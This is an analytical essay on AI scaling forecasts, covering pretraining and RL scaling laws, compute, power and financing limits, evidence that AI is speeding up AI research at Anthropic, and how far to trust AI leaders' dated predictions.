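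A forecaster in 2023 who expected capabilities to keep rising was right, even if they wrongly expected a GPT-5 with a hundred times GPT-4's compute. Progress continued after the training method changed, which is fairly good evidence for the third premise. It is weaker evidence that scale alone was responsible, because somebody first had to work out how to train reasoning models, and Amodei's hypothesis does not predict when such a discovery will come.

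### What pretraining has returned since

OpenAI's newly published losses show how much its pretraining improved in the meantime. According to overfeed.news, they are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. The trend line that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted falls by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, or about 0.07 in total, which is slightly less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. OpenAI's pretraining therefore seems to have improved very little for most of the three years after GPT-4, so the pessimists of 2024 had noticed a real slowdown, at least at OpenAI.

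But the loss then fell quickly in 2026, so those who concluded that pretraining was finished were wrong. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) takes the figures to confirm that pretraining had kept its value while RL got most of the attention.

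OpenAI plotted its losses against time, and Raschka would also like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from more compute and how much from using it better. A hundredfold increase in compute could produce the same chart as a much smaller increase combined with two years of efficiency improvements.

Better recipes can save a lot of compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and six years of better model recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. If the two gains multiply, developers in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the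 compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's new recipe matches the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

These results mostly support the Big Blob hypothesis. Data quality, the third item on Amodei's list, contributed more than changes to the model did. Those changes gave a 3.7-fold gain, which is small next to the growth in compute, which had been about fivefold in a single year. However, Patel and Han's runs were tiny and their tests fairly easy, and some techniques help only in large models.

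### How far the RL curves reach

The most thorough public study of RL scaling is Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The team, mostly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on it. They found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with RL compute C, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling on R. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

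The team measured B at about 2 for its best recipe. With B = 2, the model has made 20% of its possible gain at half of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a fourfold increase in compute. Pretraining loss, by contrast, has followed a single curve over many orders of magnitude. In this respect, Amodei's claim that RL scales "just the same" does not hold when a developer simply trains one model for longer on one set of problems.

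The forecasts were good. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on mathematics problems, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts reach only two to three times the compute used for the fit, and the team tested them on problems of the same kind as those in training.

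The ceiling also depended on the recipe. The best recipe levelled off at a success rate of about 61%, with a margin of 2 points between repeated runs. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

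The precise arithmetic fits Amodei's list very well, since it is a matter of numerical stability. But the team also raised the ceiling a lot by changing the formula that turns scores into adjustments of the model, which is the sort of cleverness he thinks matters little. And some methods that looked better with little compute did worse with a lot of it, so a developer who simply added compute to the early leader would have ended up with a weaker model.

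Other researchers have found steady gains with no sign of a ceiling. Meta reports that Muse Spark's success rate on its training tasks rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes similar gains over many thousands of steps. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a straight line must flatten at some point.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* how hard it is to tell beforehand whether results will follow a straight line or an S-curve. They trained two copies of a model with 14 billion parameters, one on mathematics problems and the other on mathematics and code. After 200 steps, both curves fitted almost perfectly. Training then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other began to flatten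 as the S-curve predicted. The two pretraining fits with different floors were also hard to tell apart, but here the curves diverged before compute had doubled.

The same study bears on the dispute between Amodei and Patel about generalisation. RL on mathematics reliably made models better at mathematics. On other tasks, when two models from different families were trained on the same problems, often one improved and the other got worse. The curves fitted to mathematics scores also predicted later scores well, while those for coding and planning were less reliable. Amodei could fairly answer that 48,000 mathematics problems are too narrow a training set for RL to generalise from, as fan fiction was for GPT-1. Meta reports steady gains on tasks that Muse Spark had not seen in training, though it gives no compute figures and doesn't say how much those tasks differed from the training tasks.

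### How RL depends on pretraining

Pachocki argues that methods like RL mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested a similar idea in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, showed them examples of reasoning, and then used RL on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with RL compute ranging from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP.

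The models with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and the ranking was nearly perfect at the highest RL budgets. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. The team combined the two findings in one law:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log C − log C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute, and C_ref a fixed reference value of C. The first term gives the success rate at C_ref, and the second gives the gain from each further tenfold increase in C. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

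In this setting, a developer gets the best result by scaling both pretraining and RL. For the smallest model compared in detail, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The law fits Pachocki's view fairly well, although on hard puzzles RL also brought out correct moves that had been very unlikely before. It reinforced some wrong moves too. The largest of these RL runs used about a millionth of the compute of the biggest pretraining runs, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to frontier models.

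RL compute has also grown quickly from a small base, and it can't keep growing at that rate. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A developer starting from that ratio can increase RL about 27-fold before it uses as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. At that rate, RL would match pretraining in about one and a half generations. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 is therefore probably a one-time gain from expanding a phase of training that used to take little compute.

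### More compute for each answer

Developers can also use more compute after training a model, by letting it reason for longer or try many times. Khatri and colleagues found that allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens during RL, instead of 14,000, slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling on performance. Meta runs several agents in parallel on hard problems, which gives better results than a single agent with about the same wait.

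Repeated attempts also have limits. On a planning task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues' base model solved 3.8% of problems on a single attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. If it had had a 3.8% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. It must therefore have had so little chance on most of the problems that even a thousand times more inference compute did not solve them. RL on mathematics raised the two figures to 9.9% and 51%.

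More often, though, RL raised success on one attempt and lowered success within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. The trained model had become more reliable at what it could already do but had lost some of its rarer solutions. Adding the gains from RL to those from repeated attempts will therefore sometimes count the same improvement twice. Repeated attempts also help only if something can pick out the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a program that can be tested and hard when it is a business plan.

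### What would count against the hypothesis

Amodei's list is broad enough to cover almost any success. Gains from bigger pretraining runs would fall under compute and data, and gains from RL under a different objective. If Silver's company builds a superintelligence without any human data, Amodei and Sutton could both say they had expected it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim has to rule something out, and a claim that fits every outcome doesn't help a forecaster.

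People can just as easily explain away a disappointing model by blaming poor data, an unstable training run or too little compute. Sometimes the explanation is true, as it may have been at OpenAI. But *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum post, rightly argues that because people became more confident in scaling each time pretraining beat expectations, they should become less confident when it seems to plateau.

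Suppose someone has 80% credence in the hypothesis, and thinks the next big model has a 90% chance of being clearly better if the hypothesis is true and a 50% chance if it is false. A clearly better model should raise their credence to about 88%, and a disappointing one should lower it to about 44%. If they would stay at 80% after a disappointing model, they can't count a good one as evidence for the hypothesis.

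To be fair, Amodei has named a result that would worry him, which is a new model that doesn't get any better. One model is too little, because single runs fail for ordinary reasons. A version that could really be refuted might go like this:

> The next tenfold increase in total training compute, used for today's kind of pretraining and RL, will bring at least half the average gain of the last two. The test measures these gains on tasks for which nobody built a training environment, and the models use the same compute per answer.

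The claim fails if two developers each complete such an increase, find no fault in the training and still fall short. Developers could still improve their data and recipes, as they did during the earlier increases, but a new learning algorithm such as continual learning would not count. If compute grows threefold to fivefold a year, we would know the result in about one and a half to two years.

The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and someone else might choose one third. Fixing the threshold and the tests before training starts matters more than the exact value. The developers would also have to publish how much compute they used, which they mostly don't do now.

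The events of 2024 would not have refuted this version, because nobody had said how large a gain to expect and developers who added RL got large improvements. A narrower claim, that OpenAI would keep improving its models at the old rate through larger pretraining runs alone, was probably false for about two years.

### Moore's law as a precedent

Other technologies have kept improving through changes of method. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to every two years, partly because better use of the space on the chip, one source of the early gains, was nearly exhausted. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could also run faster without making the chip hotter. When that stopped, manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip, and they later changed the shape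 of the transistor itself. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing through these changes.

RL may have taken over from pretraining in 2024 in much the same way. But the speed of a single processor, which many buyers had thought of as the same trend, almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Anyone who had planned on ever faster processors was badly wrong, even though Moore's law held. People who rely on AI forecasts face the same risk if AI keeps improving, but not at the ability they care about.

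Moore's law is also famous because it lasted. Airliners got faster for decades until about the 1960s and have barely sped up since, but people rarely cite them as a reason to trust exponential growth. A fair comparison needs many technologies, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

Doyne Farmer and François Lafond made such a comparison in their 2016 paper *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, using cost records for 53 technologies. They treated each one as a random walk with drift, meaning that the logarithm of the cost falls by a typical amount each year plus or minus a random shock. They then put themselves at past dates, forecast the following years from the data available at the time and measured the errors. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead is

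K² × (τ + τ² / m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The second comes from not knowing the true slope, and it takes over in long forecasts from short records.

Suppose a measure of AI progress has doubled every year for 14 years, with a typical shock of half a doubling. The formula gives a standard error of about 0.76 doublings two years ahead, or a factor of 1.7 in either direction. Nine years ahead, the standard error is about 1.9 doublings, or a factor of 3.8, but the expected growth is 512 times, so there would be little doubt that the measure would grow.

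Those error bars allow for bad years and for error in the measured slope, but not for a change in the underlying rate. Few measures of AI also have 14 years of comparable data; METR's time horizons, for example, go back only to 2019.

### The simplest duration rule

A cruder rule estimates the chance that a trend breaks from its age alone:

chance of lasting Y more years = past / (past + Y)

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularized this kind of reasoning in 1993. It assumes we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so the trend is as likely to be in its first tenth as in its last. A trend that is 14 years old will last at least two more years if no more than 14/16 of its life is over, and the chance of that is 14/16.

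People often date the current era of AI from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The table compares that date with 2020, when the scaling laws were published, and 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Lasts two more years | Lasts nine more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 88% | 61% |
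| 2020 | 6 years | 75% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 18% |

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the same trend. Someone who accepts the Big Blob hypothesis will date the trend from 2012 or earlier and treat RL as its latest stage, while someone who thinks RL on checkable tasks is a new method with its own ceiling will date it from 2024. The rule can't determine which of them is right.

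The rule also leaves out everything else that people know, including the money already committed to new datacentres and the possible limits on data and power. We may not be looking at the trend at a random moment, since people mostly ask how long a trend will last when it is booming or seems to be in trouble. So the rule is best used as a starting point for someone who knows nothing else. The evidence on loss curves and RL should change that person's forecast a lot for the next two years and much less for the next nine.

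The rule's 61% is the chance that the trend will still be going after nine years. It also doesn't conflict with Amodei's 90% estimate for powerful AI within ten years, because powerful AI could arrive in the third year even if the trend stopped in the fourth.

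## Whether compute, data and money will keep growing

Even a perfect scaling law predicts only the loss for a given amount of training compute, so a forecast for 2030 also requires an estimate of how much compute developers will have by then. That estimate depends on chip factories, power supplies and lenders, and the accuracy of past loss predictions is not evidence for it.

The growth rate makes a big difference to the date. Suppose a new capability needs 100 times as much training compute as today's models. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

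log 100 / log g

The wait is about 3.3 years with fourfold growth and about 6.6 years with twofold growth. Under the same scaling law, counting from December 2026, the capability would arrive in spring 2030 in the first case and summer 2033 in the second. An unconditional forecast therefore needs a growth rate for each input and an estimate of when that growth will reach a limit.

### Training runs and chips

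The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). Developers have published little about their newest training runs, so the figure mostly describes the years up to early 2025.

Part of that growth will probably end soon. The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 / 1.4). It could fall as low as 2.9-fold, since Epoch attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to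 longer training.

The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025.

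The leading companies' compute has grown faster than this supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's had been growing about fourfold a year. If both companies grew at that rate from a 20% share while the world's stock tripled each year, they would have about 80% by 2031. If the stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in about three years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the chip industry. Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly then, because even flat spending on chips keeps adding to the stock for years.

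Growth in the computing power of the largest single sites may already be slowing. Since August 2024, the record for one site has doubled every seven months. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed the sites it expected to set new records, from one with 1.1 million H100 equivalents (a unit based on an Nvidia chip) in July 2026 to one with 3.7 million in January 2028. At the old rate, the record would reach about 6.5 million by then. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so there is little time for anyone to add a bigger site than those listed. However, developers can spread a training run over several sites, so this is weak evidence about training compute.

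### Electricity and text

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, capacity growth will slow from threefold to 2.5-fold a year. By Epoch AI's estimate in *Data on AI Models*, the power needed to train the largest models has only doubled each year, partly because chips do more work per watt and training runs last longer.

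Electricity seems more likely to delay data centres than to stop them. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50% of the large data centres due in 2026 would open late or not at all. It also cites a US government laboratory's forecast that data centres of all kinds will use 6.7 to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. Epoch expects the trends in training compute, cost and power to continue through 2030. A one-year delay to every site would push a forecast back by a year, while cutting the growth factor from four to two would delay it by more than three years in the example above.

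Text may run short sooner. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, the data has to grow about 2.2-fold a year (the square root of five). By 2025, Alibaba had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If that amount grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach 300 trillion in late 2027.

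But developers can also use images, video and model-written text, and reinforcement learning produces new data every time a model attempts a task. They can also choose their text more carefully, which saved a lot of compute in Patel and Han's small experiments. Running out of public text would therefore make data more expensive and change what models learn from, which is a reason to trust the old loss curves less beyond that point.

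### Money

The cost of training the largest models is rising about 3.5-fold a year, by Epoch's latest estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1, so costs may be rising faster than they used to.

Epoch expected industry-wide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Each year, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance, so 70% more money buys about 2.5 times as much computing power (1.7 × 1.49). This matches the measured growth in chip sales.

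Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. The cloud companies' own cash is a nearer limit than weak demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

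Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Of this, $34.5 billion is for Google's TPU chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom, which profits from the sale, covers most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders receive 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not guarantee and which is repaid last.

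Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on scaling, which seems right for the next year or two. But the guarantees only shift the risk. Broadcom would probably have to pay if AI revenue disappointed, and its chip sales would fall at the same time.

The spending required becomes much harder to believe later in the decade. Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, their compute can quadruple each year only if chip sales do too, which means spending must multiply by about 2.7 each year. At that rate, spending that starts at 1% of the world's output in 2027 reaches about 19% in 2030. Epoch thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

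### Amodei's own estimate of the limit

Amodei made a similar calculation in his February interview with Patel. He roughly estimated that the industry had 10 to 15 gigawatts and was growing about threefold a year, and said this growth would have to slow once compute took up a large share of the economy. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January that Epoch's estimate for the world's AI chips was over 10 gigawatts, which agrees with his starting figure.

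Three years of tripling would give 270 to 405 gigawatts in 2029. For comparison, the United States uses electricity at an average rate of a little under 500 gigawatts. The industry would have to add two thirds of that 2029 capacity in the last year. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that year's construction would cost $7 trillion to $10 trillion, or very roughly 6 to 9% of the world's annual output.

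Threefold growth in gigawatts is probably too fast, however. Epoch's threefold growth for 2025 is in compute, and OpenAI's compute quadrupled in years when its gigawatts tripled. At the same ratio, tripling the world's compute would take only 2.25 times the electrical power. The industry would then reach the level Amodei gives for 2029 about a year later.

These limits matter more for the later part of Amodei's forecast. He gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by early 2029, and most of that period comes before these limits take effect. If it hasn't arrived by then, his numbers imply an 80% chance that it will in the following seven years. Compute would probably be growing much more slowly in those years, so the 80% needs support beyond the recent trend.

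### How better algorithms change the sum

Better algorithms would shorten the wait for a new capability. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gives a 2024 estimate that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying it by 1.8 to 5.3 a year. The next table applies the two ends of this range to the capability that needs 100 times more compute with today's algorithms.

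| Improvement in algorithms | Wait if compute grows fourfold a year | Wait if compute grows twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Equivalent to doubling compute every 14 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| Equivalent to doubling compute every 5 months | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |

The slowdown causes a delay of more than three years if algorithms don't improve, and of between 5 and 15 months if they do. However, the table assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate in both columns. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so slower growth in compute would probably slow those improvements too.

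How fast algorithms improve is very uncertain. Researchers infer the rate from how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result, and their estimates depend on the model size and test they choose. Patel and Han's combined gain of 44-fold in six years comes to only 1.9-fold a year, while Meta reports a more than tenfold saving in compute between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark. A forecaster who extends a past trend in capabilities, such as METR's time horizons, and then adds gains from better algorithms counts those gains twice, because the trend already includes them.

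### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Algorithms would improve faster if AI did more of the research. After Amodei's June essay, some critics in the press argued that Anthropic's findings contradicted his claim that capabilities were rising exponentially. In a system card (the safety report that comes with a new model), Anthropic had found no sustained, AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress.

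A trend can continue without speeding up. On Epoch AI's index, ECI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. If they keep gaining 14 points a year, the trend will hold without its pace ever doubling. Models without long reasoning gained only 6 points a year, so reasoning models more than doubled the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the acceleration to them. But that increase came from a new way of training, and would not count as AI speeding up its own development. The system card would be good evidence against a claim that AI had already doubled the speed of AI research.

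By August Anthropic was close to saying this itself. Its public risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

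METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded in November that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement used Anthropic's version of ECI and showed improvement 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

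METR's doubling and Anthropic's "not yet" are compatible because METR compared the pace with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared it with the pace its researchers could manage now without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than double.

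The evidence for the doubling has large gaps. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this lower number may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

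Some figures for individual researchers are much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers wrote eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts such estimates because METR once found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates from the code figures that researchers' output has more than doubled, assuming the code is as good as it used to be, but some of his colleagues disagree.

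Even if AI really made each researcher four times as productive, progress would speed up by less than that, because experiments still take time to run. Say a project takes six weeks of work and six weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the work four times as fast, the project takes 7.5 weeks instead of 12, which is 1.6 times as fast. If AI makes the work 40 times as fast, the whole project is still slightly less than twice as fast.

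Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would take productivity gains about ten times as large as those it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues instead that work 40 times as fast would much more than double progress. Anthropic's private estimate of a factor of almost two for August gives that objection some support.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that this feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified example, at a fifth of the necessary strength, 100 units of progress lead to 20 more, those lead to 4 more, and the total approaches 125. At a tenth, the total approaches 111. At full strength, and no lower, each 100 units would lead to another 100 without end. Naam also argues that ideas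 get harder to find and that real research is harder than benchmarks, so developers may need better AI just to keep up the present pace.

Naam published this in September, before METR's report. By the same arithmetic, a speed-up of 1.7 would give the feedback about 40% of the strength it needs to run away, well above his estimate. He says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

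Making up for slower growth in compute would take much less than runaway algorithmic progress. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the yearly factor from better algorithms would have to double, from 1.8 to 3.6 or from 5.3 to 10.6. Because these factors compound, algorithmic progress would have to be 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. METR's findings suggest that a speed-up of this size is possible.

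It is harder to know whether the speed-up would last once compute grew more slowly. Tom's Hardware quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, who thinks a compute shortage might slow such a process only in its late stages. Epoch AI replies that this depends on whether more thinking can substitute for experiments or only makes them more useful. Anthropic's experience can't settle the question, because the company's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

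## How much weight leaders' forecasts deserve

None of the four premises is certain, and Amodei, Altman and Hassabis see results that nobody outside their companies can see. That is a reason to defer to them, but their companies are worth much more if other people believe the forecast.

### Why insiders might know better

The leaders' record is some evidence of skill. Amodei and Kaplan measured the early scaling laws and correctly expected larger models to keep improving when many researchers thought the approach would fail. But their record should be discounted somewhat, because people who backed scaling in 2019 now run enormous companies partly because they were right. Interviewers rarely seek forecasts from people who were just as confident in ideas that failed.

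Leaders of AI companies also see private results. They can look at all of their company's training runs at increasing scale, including the ones that went wrong, while outsiders see only what the company publishes. For example, outsiders could not measure how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved after GPT-4 until the company published a series of losses in 2026.

Leaders' clearest advantage in forecasting is that they can use models before release. If METR's time horizon doubles every 89 days, someone who uses a model six months before the public does is about two doublings ahead. That person nearly knows what the public will have by next spring, but six months is only a twentieth of the period covered by a ten-year forecast.

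### Why their word needs a discount

The obvious problem with leaders' forecasts is that leaders have a financial stake in them. Azhar (2026) finds in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Anthropic therefore needs to keep releasing better models, and it needs investors to expect that it will.

Recruitment also puts pressure on leaders to predict fast progress. A researcher who thinks AI will transform the world within three years has a strong reason to join a leading company now and take part of the pay in shares. A chief executive who says "perhaps in fifteen years" will find it harder to hire that person.

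Some forecasters have a commercial interest in pessimism. When Ilya Sutskever said in 2024 that gains from bigger models had levelled off, he had just founded a company with less money and computing power than its rivals. TIME pointed out that a breakdown in scaling would help him catch up. Professional sceptics have a commercial interest too, because they sell books and newsletters.

Leaders' forecasts can be biased even if everyone is honest, because people who believe in scaling are more likely to work on it. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 believe in scaling. If 30% of the believers and 3% of the doubters join the leading AI companies, the companies get 90 believers and 21 doubters. About 81% of their researchers then believe in scaling, compared with 30% of the field, even though everyone has seen the same evidence. Agreement among the heads of AI companies is weak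 evidence for the same reason, since someone who thought scaling was hopeless would be unlikely to start one.

### Are leaders better informed than outsiders?

In December 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that industry leaders' forecasts deserve little extra trust. They thought it was too early to conclude that scaling had stopped working. But the industry had quickly switched from promising ever larger models to promising gains from inference, and they took the speed of that switch as a sign that its leaders were "not significantly better informed than the rest of us".

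They also argued that technical expertise isn't a strong reason to defer to insiders, because universities have just as much of it. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, reasonably asked what this claim was based on. Universities have plenty of people who understand neural networks, but very few of them have watched a frontier training run, and some of what matters for this forecast can only be learned that way.

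Willison (2024) recommended the essay on 19 December. The next day OpenAI announced o3, whose results were an early test of the essay's argument. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored between 76% and 88%, depending on how much compute it used, while GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Altman had presumably seen early results when he posted in November that there was no wall.

People inside OpenAI knew before the public did that o3 was promising and that Orion had disappointed. OpenAI's leaders publicly shared only the good news, so an outsider who trusted them would have been right about o3 but wrong about Orion.

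By 2026 the information gap was even harder to deny. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased model that was clearly better than its predecessors at substituting for the company's researchers. Altman changed his mind about what computers could ever prove after working with OpenAI's internal models. The essay's argument therefore looks wrong as a claim about the next several months.

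The case for discounting leaders' forecasts is much stronger for the long run than for the short run. Seeing an unreleased model gives a leader one more data point at the end of a trend, which helps little in predicting what AI will do ten years from now. Hassabis may have had good reasons to bring his date for AGI so much closer within a few months in 2026, but such a large change shows that the date was never very firm.

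Some private evidence now reaches the public through people with less at stake than company leaders. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models came from staff who had worked inside the company. The estimate deserves more weight than the same claim from Anthropic's chief executive, even though much of the evidence behind it was redacted.

### Scoring the dated forecasts

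We can score a forecast only if it has a deadline, an event that people can check and a commitment stronger than "could" or "may". Many well-known statements lack at least one of these. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that a model "could" seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation within two or three years. That arguably happened, but he would not have been wrong if it hadn't, so he gets no credit for it. Altman's January 2025 statement that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year can't be scored for the same reason.

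The next table lists forecasts that are firmer, though several still lack a good definition.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | How to judge it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Share of new code across the industry in September 2025 | Miss |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI emerges in late 2026 or early 2027 | Work at the level of top experts in most fields by the end of March 2027 | Open |
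| Altman, January 2025 | AGI "probably" arrives during Trump's term | Needs an agreed definition; deadline January 2029 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see" systems that reach novel insights | A new result, found by a model, that specialists accept | Hit |
| Hassabis, May 2025 | AGI arrives just after 2030 | All the cognitive abilities of a person, but not before 2030 | Open |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Ask one | Miss |
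| Marcus, March 2024 | No GPT-5 in 2024, or a disappointing one | OpenAI's releases that year | Hit |
| Marcus, December 2025 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Needs an agreed definition | Open |

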